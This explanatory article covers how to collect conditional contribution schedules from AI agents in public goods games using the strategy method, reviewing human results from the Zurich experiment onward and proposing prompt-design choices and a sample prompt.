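# Eliciting conditional contribution schedules from AI agents with the strategy method

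## What a contribution schedule measures and how it was first collected from people

In a public goods game, each player in a group splits an endowment between a private account and a shared pot that pays every player. The group earns most if everyone gives, but each player earns more by holding back. A contribution schedule lists what one player would give for each average amount the others might give. Economists have collected these schedules from people since around 2000, mainly to learn how many people cooperate only if others do. More recently, a few researchers have given the same task to AI agents, meaning large language models that read a description of the game and return a decision.

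Researchers collect a whole list because a single amount is hard to interpret. An agent that gives half its endowment may give that much whatever the others do, or it may be matching what it expects from them and would stop as soon as they stopped. The difference shows only when the agent meets players who give nothing, and finding out that late may be harmful.

### The game and its payoffs

The standard version has four players with 20 tokens each. Every player chooses a contribution g, anywhere from 0 to 20, and keeps the rest. Earnings follow one formula:

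own payoff = 20 − g + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, the amount each player receives for every token anyone puts in the pot. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, for a net loss of 0.6. The other three players also receive 0.4 each, so the group earns 1.6 from a token that would have been worth 1 in a private account.

If nobody contributes, each player ends with 20 tokens. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. But if one player keeps everything while the other three give everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. A player who gives all 20 tokens while the others give nothing does worst, ending with 8 while the others end with 28 each.

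A player who cares only about tokens should contribute zero, whatever the others do. The method also depends on each extra token having the same effect however much the others give: the giver loses 0.6 tokens and the other three gain 1.2 between them. So a selfish player has no reason to give more when others give more, and neither does a simple altruist who values other people's tokens at some fixed fraction of their own. The altruist should give all 20 tokens at every level of the others' giving if that fraction is above one half, and none if it is below. Both players would produce a flat schedule. A rising schedule has to come from something else, such as reciprocity, a dislike of unequal earnings, a wish to do what others do, or a misreading of the payoffs.

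### Why a gift cannot show reciprocity

Much of the work on generosity in AI agents has used one-way allocation tasks. In the best known, the dictator game, one participant receives some money and decides how much of it, if any, to share with a recipient who cannot influence the decision. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, gave this game to agents built on several families of language models, varying the agents' personas and the framing of the task. Ma found that how closely the agents resembled human givers depended heavily on the model and the prompt, with no clear pattern.

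Even if an agent gave the same amount every time, that amount would not measure reciprocity, which means responding to kindness with kindness and to unkindness with unkindness, even at a cost and with no future gain. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, describe its positive side as bearing costs to help those who have helped. In a dictator game, the recipient has not helped or harmed anyone, so the agent has no conduct to respond to.

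Two agents that each give 8 of their 20 tokens in the dictator game can act differently when each is placed in a separate public goods game with three free riders, players who contribute nothing. If the first agent matches the free riders and gives 0, all four players in its game end with 20 tokens. If the second agent still gives 8, it ends with 15.2 tokens and each free rider ends with 23.2.

If each agent is next grouped with three players who contribute all 20 tokens, the first agent matches again, and everyone ends with 32. The second agent still gives 8, which leaves it with 39.2 and its partners with 27.2 each. It behaved the same way in both groups, but it was exploited in the first and profited from its partners' contributions in the second. The dictator game would not have revealed this difference between the agents, because they behaved identically in it.

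When someone plays the public goods game once in the ordinary way, they contribute without knowing what the others give. This is called an unconditional contribution, and it depends on both what the player wants and what the player expects the others to give. Someone who gives 8 may always give 8, or may be a strict matcher who guesses that the others will average 8. Someone who gives nothing may be a free rider, or a matcher who expects the others to give nothing. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, separate the two influences with contribution schedules, in which each line specifies what the others give so that the player doesn't have to guess.

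### The strategy method

Researchers collect contribution schedules with the strategy method, which the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1967 for an experiment on oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. It was later used in public goods games. A player states a decision for every situation that could arise, before anyone knows which one will. The other players' choices then determine which situation occurs, and the experimenter carries out the decision the player stated for it.

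The alternative is a direct response, in which the player decides after seeing what the others contributed. This is closer to ordinary life, but it yields one observation at a time. If the others average 6 tokens, the experimenter learns what the player does at 6 but not at 0 or 20.

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player chooses after seeing whether the first cooperated. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, used a version in which each player either sends or keeps. If both send, each earns 20 points; if both keep, each earns 10. If only one sends, the sender earns nothing and the keeper earns 30.

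If the first player sends and the second sends back, the second player may be reciprocating or may be an altruist who would send regardless. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the second player would do if the first player kept. The strategy method collects the second player's choice for both cases. A conditional cooperator sends back only if the first player sends. In the four-player public goods game, the same method covers 21 cases, one for each whole-number average contribution from 0 to 20.

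### The Zurich experiment

Before 2001, researchers mostly inferred conditional cooperation from patterns in ordinary play. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) created the design that nearly everyone has used since. They acknowledge that Axel Ockenfels had obtained similar results from a comparable design in 1999.

They recruited 44 students at the University of Zurich, all in their first or second semester and none studying economics. The students sat at computers in 11 groups of four and read the rules of the game described above. Every student then answered all 10 control questions about the game correctly before learning what decisions they would have to make.

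Each student made two decisions. The first was the unconditional contribution, a single number from 0 to 20. The second was the contribution table, which appeared on a new screen and had 21 entries. For each possible average contribution of the other three members, rounded to a whole number, the student typed in how much he or she would contribute. Students had no time limit and did not yet know what anyone else had chosen.

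The experimenters tied the table to real money so that students' answers would have consequences. Each student had a member number from 1 to 4 within the group. After everyone had finished, a randomly chosen participant threw a four-sided die. The table counted for the member whose number came up, and the unconditional contributions counted for the other three. Each student therefore had a one in four chance that their table would count, and any of its 21 entries could determine their contribution.

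The instructions contained worked examples, including one that Fischbacher and colleagues give in the paper. Four members make unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens. The die roll selects the fourth member, so an entry from her table replaces her 10. The other three contributed an average of 6 tokens, and she entered 5 for that average. The pot therefore holds 4 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 23 tokens.

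Each member receives 0.4 × 23 = 9.2 tokens from the pot. Including the tokens they kept, the first three members earn 25.2, 23.2 and 21.2, and the fourth earns 24.2. If she had entered 0 next to the 6, the pot would have held 18 and she would have earned 27.2. Her entry of 5 therefore reduced her own earnings by 3 tokens and raised the other three members' earnings by 2 tokens each.

The incentive was not equally strong in every line of the table. The entry at 20 counted only if the other three members contributed at least 59 of their 60 tokens between them, but the average unconditional contribution in the experiment was only 6.7 tokens. A student who expected the others to contribute about that much could enter large contributions in the lines near 20 at almost no expected cost. Entries in the low and middle lines were the most likely to cost real money.

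### What the 44 students did

On average, the students gave more the more the others gave. If they had all been purely selfish, all 44 tables would have contained only zeros. The individual schedules didn't all follow the average pattern, but fell into a few quite different shapes.

| Type of schedule | Students | Mean unconditional contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 22 | 8.4 |
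| Free rider | 13 | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | 9.0 |
| Other | 3 | 12.7 |

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, with schedules that rose with the others' contributions. Sixteen of these never lowered their contribution as the others' average went up. Four of the 16 sat exactly on the diagonal, meaning that they matched the others token for token in all 21 entries. Another five had a clear upward trend with small dips along the way. (Fischbacher and colleagues do not describe the remaining one.)

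Thirteen students were free riders, who entered 0 in every line. Six had hump-shaped schedules. On average, they roughly matched the others' contributions up to about 10 tokens, then gave steadily less as the others gave more. Of the remaining three, one entered 1 in every line and two had schedules with no clear pattern. None of the students was an unconditional cooperator, someone who contributes a high amount whatever the others give.

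Even the conditional cooperators tended to give less than their partners. Only 11.9% of their entries (about 55 of 462) exceeded what the others gave, and most of the students who didn't match exactly deviated in their own favour. Fischbacher and colleagues call this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias" and suggest it helps explain why contributions decline when groups play repeatedly.

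The right-hand column of the table shows that the free riders' unconditional contributions averaged 2.0 tokens, even though they had entered only zeros in their schedules. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that a selfish player might contribute in the unconditional role to draw more out of a fourth player with a rising schedule.

Giving an extra token to influence the fourth player is unlikely to pay off. It costs the giver 0.6 tokens and raises the average of the three first movers by a third of a token. A fourth player who matches the average exactly would then give another third of a token, and the giver's share of that is about 0.13. Ignoring rounding, the fourth player would have to give more than 4.5 extra tokens for each one-token rise in the average before the giver came out ahead. It seems more likely that a few of the 13 made a mistake or felt briefly generous. Either way, the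 table is the cleaner measure, because the other three contributions are already set and the player whose table counts has nobody left to influence.

### Why the game had only one round

The students knew they would play only one anonymous round, so they could not build a reputation or benefit later from encouraging others to contribute. Each token entered in the table costs the person who entered it 0.6 if that entry is used. If the students had expected ten rounds, even one who cared only about their own earnings might have matched the others' contributions to keep them contributing in later rounds. A rising schedule could then have reflected either reciprocity or investment.

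This is why the table can be read as a preference, and why it also shows how much a student would give up to act on that preference. A student who matches exactly is willing to give up 6 tokens to match an average contribution of 10, and 12 tokens to match an average of 20.

Fischbacher and colleagues call the schedule an unambiguous measure of a person's willingness to cooperate conditionally. Two decades later, Gächter and colleagues call it a "proxy". The later wording is safer because, although playing a single round rules out reputation as an explanation, a student may still have misunderstood the payoffs, and the schedule cannot separate reciprocity from a dislike of unequal earnings.

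Researchers have checked whether people give the same schedule when asked again. The Zurich students completed a second, hypothetical table in a questionnaire after the experiment, and their answers were almost identical to the paid ones, though they may simply have remembered what they had typed. Evidence over longer periods is more mixed. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) reviews several earlier studies. In one, people completed the task three times over five months, and half chose the same strategy every time. Of that half, 71% were conditional cooperators. In another study, only 37% kept to one strategy across five repetitions.

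Baader and colleagues then tested whether the same person stays a conditional cooperator when the payoffs change. Their participants played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and no feedback between games. More than 70% changed their strategy as second mover at least once. Participants cooperated conditionally more often when they had less to gain from defecting and when defecting would have hurt the first mover more. "Conditional cooperator" therefore describes how someone plays a game with particular payoffs, rather than a fixed trait.

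How the game is presented affects how much people contribute, even when the payoffs stay the same. Gächter and colleagues compared the standard game with one in which 80 tokens start in the pot and each player decides how many to withdraw, up to 20. Leaving a token in the pot is equivalent to contributing it. In a one-shot game with simultaneous decisions, their online participants contributed 52% of their tokens in the standard version but left only 39% of the tokens they could withdraw in the other. The schedules also showed fewer conditional cooperators and more free riders in the withdrawal version.

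### The human benchmark today

The original experiment tested only 44 students in Zurich, which is limited evidence about people in general. In the broadest check, *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants. Researchers had not always classified schedules by the same criteria, so Thöni and Volk tightened the definitions and applied them to every participant. The original results largely held up. Conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern, free riding was frequent, and unconditional cooperation above a minimal amount was very rare. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (Otsubo, Kido and Mori, 2026) cites the pooled data as showing that about 10% of participants across samples have hump-shaped schedules.

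Baader and colleagues note that the share of conditional cooperators was similar across the 17 experiments, although group size and the marginal per capita return varied. This is in slight tension with their own finding that people switch strategies when payoffs change. But comparing different people in different studies is a weaker test than changing the payoffs for the same person, and the games also differed.

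Results from individual samples can still differ greatly from those in Zurich. Eichenseer and Moser ran the task online in December 2018 with 232 workers in the United States, using the definitions of Thöni and Volk. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) reports on 265 respondents in Hungary, mostly university students. The researchers classified them by the original Zurich rules but counted unconditional cooperators separately.

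| Type of schedule | Zurich, 44 students | United States, 232 online workers | Hungary, 265 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 50.0% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| Free rider | 29.5% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Hump-shaped | 13.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Unconditional cooperator | none | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Other | 6.8% | 0.9% | 9.8% |

Some of the gap may reflect where the participants lived. Eichenseer and Moser point out that an earlier American sample had 80.6% conditional cooperators, very close to their own figure. The Hungarian numbers need more caution because nobody was paid, the return was 0.5 per token instead of 0.4, and only 138 of the 265 respondents answered both comprehension questions correctly.

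The table may also make people look more cooperative than they are. Eichenseer and Moser had the same 232 workers play the sequential prisoner's dilemma. Of those who cooperated conditionally there, 93.3% also had a rising schedule in the public goods game. But of the 78 workers who kept their points in both cases of the prisoner's dilemma, 44 had a rising schedule too, and only 27 were free riders in both games. The longer task may have confused some people, who then filled in a rising pattern without meaning much by it.

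A second complaint is that the label "conditional cooperator" covers people who give much less than the others. Someone who gives 1 token for every 3 that the others give has a rising schedule, so they get the same label as someone who matches in full. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* objects that a person who consistently gives less than the others is not cooperating. In the Hungarian sample, 42.6% of respondents matched the others exactly, which is only about half of those whom the original rules would call conditional cooperators.

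The hump-shaped schedule has had less attention, and researchers have often dismissed it as noise. Otsubo and colleagues disagree, partly because it has appeared repeatedly in laboratories in several countries and in a field study of forest management in rural Ethiopia. They also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread. The hump-shaped strategy did best in groups of roughly 7 to 13, when the public good was produced more or less all at once after enough players had contributed. Under those conditions, it makes sense to contribute until the good is secure and then keep one's tokens. The standard game has no such threshold, so the simulations cannot explain why six students in Zurich answered as they did, but they are a reason not to assume that a hump is an error.

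Few people contribute a lot regardless of what the others do, and this may be the most distinctive human result to compare with an AI agent's. Most samples include only a handful of such people, though a few studies have found more, up to 15% in one case. An agent that entered 20 in every line of the table would look generous in a dictator game, but very few people fill in the table that way.

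## Writing the game for an AI agent

A designer who wants to compare an AI agent with these human samples must decide how much of the human experiment to copy. The standard game has two decades of results to compare against. But a language model's training data probably included descriptions of that game, and some of the game's features, such as cash payment, make little sense for a model.

### Endowment, group size and return

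The natural default is 20 tokens, four players and a return of 0.4, because so many human schedules come from that game. Economists still use these numbers. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) used them with participants in Bonn. If a designer changes them, the return has to stay between 1/n and 1, where n is the number of players. Below 1/n, a token in the pot earns the group less than a token kept. Above 1, a player earns more by contributing a token than by keeping it, so the dilemma disappears.

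Within those limits, human schedules change surprisingly little with the return or group size. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, collected schedules online from 936 people in groups of 3 or 9, with a return of 0.4 or 0.8. Doubling the return cuts the net cost of contributing a token from 0.6 to 0.2, and tripling the group size triples the group's total earnings from that token. But the mix of types was much the same in every condition, with 80.9% conditional cooperators overall. A second experiment with 1,200 people, in groups of 3 or 30, gave similar results.

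The return did affect what people contributed when they played the game in the ordinary way. In groups of three, doubling the return raised contributions by about 1 token out of 10. It also raised people's guesses about what others would contribute, and Gächter and Marino Fages attribute most of the effect to those guesses. Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, had the same people fill in tables for groups of different sizes. The share of conditional cooperators again stayed stable, though people's strategies implied that they expected more cooperation in larger groups.

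A designer can therefore adjust the parameters moderately and still compare the results with human data, unless the group is very small. With two players, the "average of the others" is one player's contribution. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses three players because that is the smallest group in which conditional cooperation can involve more than two players.

The size of the payoffs also affects how language models play, although in theory it shouldn't, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the incentives. Han, Huynh and colleagues tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), using five commercial models, most of them small. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers multiplied by ten factors from 0.01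 to 1,000. They ran 10,000 games in five languages.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the stakes rose. The largest shifts came at the low end, where the penalties were fractions. Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, but an inconsistency in the Chinese and Arabic prompts weakens this comparison. They listed penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward. Designers who translate a prompt should check that the instructions still match the payoffs.

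Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found no qualitative change when they multiplied the payoffs of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by 3 or by 10. The two results are compatible because these payoffs were whole numbers both before and after the change. It seems safest to keep fractions out of the prompt, so the 0.4 in the usual instructions could become "Every 10 tokens in the pot pay 4 tokens to each player", which is the same rule. Repeating the task with 100 tokens would show whether a model's schedule keeps its shape.

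### Playing once and anonymously

Many public goods games that researchers have given to language models last several rounds. A designer can't reuse those prompts unchanged, because repeated play gives the agent a motive to contribute now to influence later rounds, which the Zurich design ruled out.

Suppose three partners each match the average of what the others gave in the previous round. An agent that contributes one extra token loses 0.6 at once. In the next round, each partner gives a third of a token more, and the agent gets back 0.4. Because the partners also match one another, they give two-thirds of a token more in total in the round after that, which returns another 0.27. The agent therefore gets back more than it lost if at least two rounds follow the extra contribution.

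If the agent thinks there may be later rounds or that its reputation is at stake, it has a reason to give more to groups that already give a lot, even if it is selfish, because a token is wasted on partners who give nothing whatever happens. The prompt therefore has to state that the game is played only once and anonymously.

The designer should promise only the anonymity that the game provides. The game can keep players from learning who gave what, but someone will probably read the agent's answers, and the model may suspect this.

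An AI agent may ignore a statement that the game is played only once. In repeated games between people, the chance of another round is the strongest influence on cooperation, but *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did not respond to it. A designer could test for this by collecting a second schedule with a prompt that describes the game as lasting ten rounds. If the schedule is much steeper with ten rounds, the model is taking the future into account. If the two schedules are identical, the model may be reciprocating in both cases, or it may have ignored the number of rounds and answered from a habit suited to repeated play.

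### Who the other players are

The other players in the Zurich experiment were fellow students. An AI agent's partners could be people, copies of the same model or other models, and the model has to guess which if the prompt doesn't specify.

Describing the partners as people keeps the task closest to the human one, but it is a lie unless people take part, and experimental economists avoid deceiving participants. People also react to the mention of AI. Atella-Suri and Kube told some participants that others in their group might use AI to help them decide. Unconditional contributions were 7.39 tokens in that condition, against 9.53 when nobody could use AI. The share of conditional cooperators stayed roughly the same, so mentioning AI seems to have changed what participants expected others to contribute more than how they would respond to those contributions.

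For models, the effect of naming the partner depends on what else is in the prompt. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds with 10 points per round. They described the partner either as another AI agent or, falsely, as the same model. The description changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. Models told to put collective welfare first generally gave less to a supposed copy, and models told to maximise their own payoff gave more, although Llama 4 Maverick did not fit the pattern. When neither player was given a goal, the difference was about half a point or less.

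Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the partner's name each round and no longer asked for reasoning. The largest difference fell to about 1.3 points. In a third experiment, four real copies played together, and Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when the prompt named the others as copies, the opposite of what it did in pairs. The description of the partner affects contributions, but the first experiment did not provide enough information to predict the direction.

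An agent has a respectable argument for cooperating with a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma that Kundu and colleagues used, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone cooperator earns nothing. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability p and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2p points on average, which is more than the 1 point from mutual defection when p is above one half. This reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice does not cause the other player's.

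Several models seem to follow it anyway. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to theirs, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. The wording took several attempts because the first version said only that the models were similar to their opponent, which they read in at least three incompatible ways. Some models also cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score without revealing it. This kind of cooperation was much harder to achieve in a three-player public goods game.

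How similar the models actually are may also matter, regardless of what the prompt says about their similarity. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared how 23 models represent the same texts internally, then had all 276 possible pairs play several games, including a five-round public goods game. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated more. The players saw each other's choices and reasoning after each round, so similar models may have cooperated more because they could predict each other more easily.

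Knowing that the partners are copies should affect the agent's contribution table less than its unconditional contribution. Each line of the table already states what the others gave, so the agent learns nothing more about their choice from knowing they are copies. That knowledge could still affect how much the agent cares about them. It is sensible to describe the partners truthfully and to collect a second schedule with a different kind of partner before drawing conclusions about the agent in general.

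### Labels and stated goals

Instructions for human subjects usually avoid loaded words, and there is more reason to avoid them with language models. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on four models playing a prisoner's dilemma. When the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time, even when the framing and payoffs changed. Renaming the actions Circle and Square produced noisy, mixed play in all four models. The words "contribute" and "public good" may also push models somewhat toward cooperation.

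Neutral labels still have to be listed in some order, and that order can change an agent's choices. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 models through several classic experiments, varying one detail at a time. Swapping the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Changes of this sort had significant effects in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes that added content, such as a moral framing or a selfish persona (a line assigning the agent a character), had effects in 56 of 111.

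Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on four models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, collecting 100 valid answers for each condition. Assigning a persona significantly changed the results in 35.7% of comparisons across several economic games, but in only 12.5% of those in the public goods game. Replacing an open question with a list of options changed the results in 55% of comparisons. They advise against personas unless the research is about them, and prefer open answers where possible.

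Giving the agent a goal is a larger intervention than changing a label. Kundu and colleagues instructed their models to maximise their total points, and when the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. A table of zeros obtained under that instruction mainly shows that the agent followed it. Likewise, if the agent is told to help the group, high contributions mainly show that it complied.

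Instructions that give an agent a goal do not reliably work as intended. Han and colleagues told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish at every payoff scale, and in Qwen the gap was 68 percentage points even at the larger scales. To measure an agent's own disposition, it is better to explain the payoffs and set no goal. A designer who wants to know how a deployed agent will behave should instead use the instructions it will have in deployment, and treat the schedule as a product of both the model and those instructions.

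### What replaces money

The students in Zurich wanted money, so a table of zeros was easy to interpret, but a language model can't spend what it earns. In one check in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), the prompt reproduces a human experiment's instructions, including a promise of cash and a request to raise one's hand with questions. Writing the endowment in dollars, as in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), gives the model a familiar unit but still no use for the money.

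The simplest replacement is tokens with no use at all. Acting selfishly then means trying for a high score. An agent that enters zeros may be treating the game as a puzzle with a right answer, and one that enters 20 on every line has given up nothing it could have used. Some models have objected to the premise. Wang and colleagues cite one that said it could not "participate in surveys nor accept tokens as payment".

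Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments, of which four described a hypothetical payment scheme, six did not, and two did so for some tasks. In their own tests, mentioning payment did not substantially change how consistently models chose between budgets. They suggest that people are paid so that they answer truthfully, and that models have less reason to misreport. That may be right, but it doesn't explain what a model gives up when it gives tokens away. *Artificial Effort* (2026) has a design that would help here. It independently varies whether a model is offered pay and whether it is asked to simulate a human, so that researchers can separate a response to the offer from an imitation of how people respond to it.

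The agent's earnings could also go to a user. "Selfish" then means something closer to loyal, because entering zeros protects the user's money, while matching generous partners spends it to reward strangers. Users may not want the zeros, though. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people rated how appropriate they found different decisions in the dictator game and a related bargaining game. Approval peaked at the same amount, 5 on a scale that ran to 10, whether a person or a language model made the decision.

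Payoffs could also go to a cause, but each player needs a different one. If all four players earn money for the same charity, the charity receives 1.6 from each contributed token and 1 from each kept token, so every agent that cares about it should contribute everything. With different charities, individual and group interests conflict again, and "selfish" means favouring one's own cause. The schedule would depend on how much the model prefers that cause to the others, which the designer would have to measure separately.

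Finally, the experimenter can carry out the decisions in a real group of agents and let them spend their tokens on something that helps with a later task, such as computing time. A selfish agent then keeps resources for its own work, which is probably the nearest equivalent to selfishness in the human game. This works only if doing well in the later task is one of the model's goals.

Carrying out the decisions also makes the instructions true, although each table has only a one in four chance of counting. Gächter and Marino Fages worried about how low this chance gets in large groups, where it can fall to one in 30. They compared the usual procedure with one that gave every player's table a 50% chance of counting, and found similar types under both. People's schedules, at least, do not seem to depend much on the strength of the incentive.

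### Recognising the experiment

The Zurich experiment is famous enough that its main finding, that people give more when others give more, may be in a language model's training data. A model that reproduces this finding would produce a convincing rising schedule without responding to the game.

Bin Tareaf's study is the most direct test of this risk. It ran each experiment in its familiar form, with a new cover story, with a new surface and shifted numbers, and with payoffs changed so that the well-known human behaviour was no longer advantageous. The clearest results come from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, but people still tend to reject offers below about a third of the points. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, and so should have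 rejected any offer below 40.

Only one of the 12 models, the only one with reasoning training, put its threshold in the right place. Another, Qwen3-32B, began rejecting offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. Its threshold was where people usually set theirs and had little to do with the new payoffs. Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the game, whether they recognised each experiment. Their answers did not predict any of their behaviour, so a designer cannot rule out recitation just by asking. All 12 models were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and stronger ones may both remember more and calculate better.

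To disguise a contribution schedule task, the prompt might describe workshops paying into a shared repair fund, with five players, 30 tokens and a return of 0.3. Human results for different group sizes and returns suggest that these numbers would not change the benchmark much. The story might change it, since people contribute less when the same game asks them to withdraw tokens instead of putting them in, so it is better to use two or three unrelated stories than one.

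If only the story changes, matching the others' contributions still looks reasonable, so the payoffs are worth changing too. If each contributed token returns 1.2 tokens to the giver, a selfish agent and an altruistic one should both contribute their full endowment on every line of the schedule. An agent that still matches the others loses 0.2 tokens for every token it holds back. It may be reciting a familiar answer, misreading the payoffs, or willing to give up tokens to punish low contributors. This version is a proposal adapted from Bin Tareaf's approach.

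### A sample prompt

The wording below applies these choices to the standard game. It is new and untested. It doesn't name the game, assign a persona or set a goal.

| Wording | Reason |
|---|---|
| "You are one of four players. The other three are AI agents that run on the same model as you. Each of you acts for a different person." | The model does not have to guess who its partners are. The description must be true, and a second version should use another kind of partner. |
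| "Each player has 20 tokens and divides them between account A and account B." | This keeps the standard endowment and avoids words like "contribute" and "cooperate". Half of the runs should swap the two accounts. |
| "A token in account A is worth 1 token to the player who put it there. Every 10 tokens in account B, whoever put them there, pay 4 tokens to each player. Other amounts pay in proportion." | The return is 0.4, but the model sees only whole numbers. |
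| "For example, if the players put 0, 5, 10 and 15 tokens in account B, they end with 32, 27, 22 and 17 tokens." | Wang and colleagues recommend examples for complex tasks. Four different amounts are less likely to suggest a correct answer than a single repeated one. |
| "Each token a player holds at the end pays 1 cent to the person that player acts for." | Tokens have a use, but the agent has no instruction to collect them. The experimenter has to pay, and should read a table of zeros as possible loyalty to the user. |
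| "You will play this game once. The players will not meet again, and no player will learn which of the others chose what." | The agent cannot gain from later rounds or from a reputation. |
| "First, choose how many tokens to put in account B without knowing what the others choose. Then, for each average amount the others might put in account B, choose how many you would put in." | These are the two decisions from Zurich, so the answers are comparable with the human ones. |
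| "A random draw will pick one player. That player's second decision will count. For the other three, the first decision will count." | Any line of the table could affect the payments, provided that the experimenter really makes the draw. |

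## Collecting the answers: one table or many separate questions

With the sample prompt, the agent fills in the whole table at once, as the Zurich students did. A designer could instead ask about each level of the others' contributions in a fresh conversation, so that the model answers for an average of 6 without having seen any other line. Or the designer could ask for a rule, in words or as a short program, that turns any average into a contribution. The format affects both the answers and what a researcher can conclude from them about types of player.

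### The table

A table collects all 21 answers in one reply, so the researcher can see whether a reply with 0 in the lowest line also has 20 in the highest, and can classify the schedule as Fischbacher and colleagues classified each student's. The students also saw all 21 lines on one screen, so the comparison with human samples is fair in that respect.

The drawback of using one table is that a language model fills it in one entry at a time, with its earlier entries in view. After writing 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is likely to write 4 next, even if it would have answered that question differently on its own.

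There is some evidence that models produce tidy patterns when they can see their own answers. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices. When the probability was one third, Gemma 4 chose the letter exactly three times out of ten in 44 of its 48 sequences. Independent random choices would have produced exactly three in about 12 of the 48.

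Earlier answers can also shift later answers to different questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) gave 22 models a question such as whether chess is a sport, inserted a yes or a no as the model's own reply, and then asked something else about chess. Changing the inserted answer made the model more likely to say yes to the new question for some pairs of questions and less likely for others, although the prompt contained no instruction to be consistent. The experiment used yes-or-no questions, so the size of the effect in a table of numbers is unknown.

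*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for researchers in public administration, recommends one question per prompt if cost is no concern, because models anchor on earlier questions. *SCBO* (2026), which deals with simulated social surveys, treats the same dependence as a reason to put several questions in one prompt, since people's answers also influence one another. Both points apply to some extent to contribution schedules. The tables that people fill in may also be a little too tidy because their answers influence one another.

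With small models, the greater risk is a garbled table. Wang and colleagues had four models make 25 decisions about dividing a budget, one by one in a continuing conversation or all in a single prompt. They scored the consistency of the choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some stable set of preferences could explain all 25. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.99 in both formats. But with a single prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 0.98 to 0.74 in choices about risk, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.97 to 0.76 in choices about sharing. An erratic table from a small model may therefore reflect the format more than the model's disposition.

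### Separate questions and the lost link between them

Separate prompts hide the earlier entries from the model, but they also remove the link between one answer and the next. Suppose a researcher asks a model many times what it would give if the others give 0, and many times what it would give if they give 20. At both levels, half the answers are 0 and half are 20. At least two very different populations would produce these results.

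| Population | One half | Other half | Answers when others give 0 | Answers when others give 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds to the others | Free riders, who always give 0 | Unconditional cooperators, who always give 20 | Half 0, half 20 | Half 0, half 20 |
| Everybody responds to the others | Matchers, who give 0 and then 20 | Reverse matchers, who give 20 and then 0 | Half 0, half 20 | Half 0, half 20 |

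The average contribution is 10 tokens at both levels in both populations, so both average schedules are flat. More repetitions only make the researcher more certain of the half-and-half split at each level. They don't show the joint distribution, which is how the answers at 0 pair with the answers at 20.

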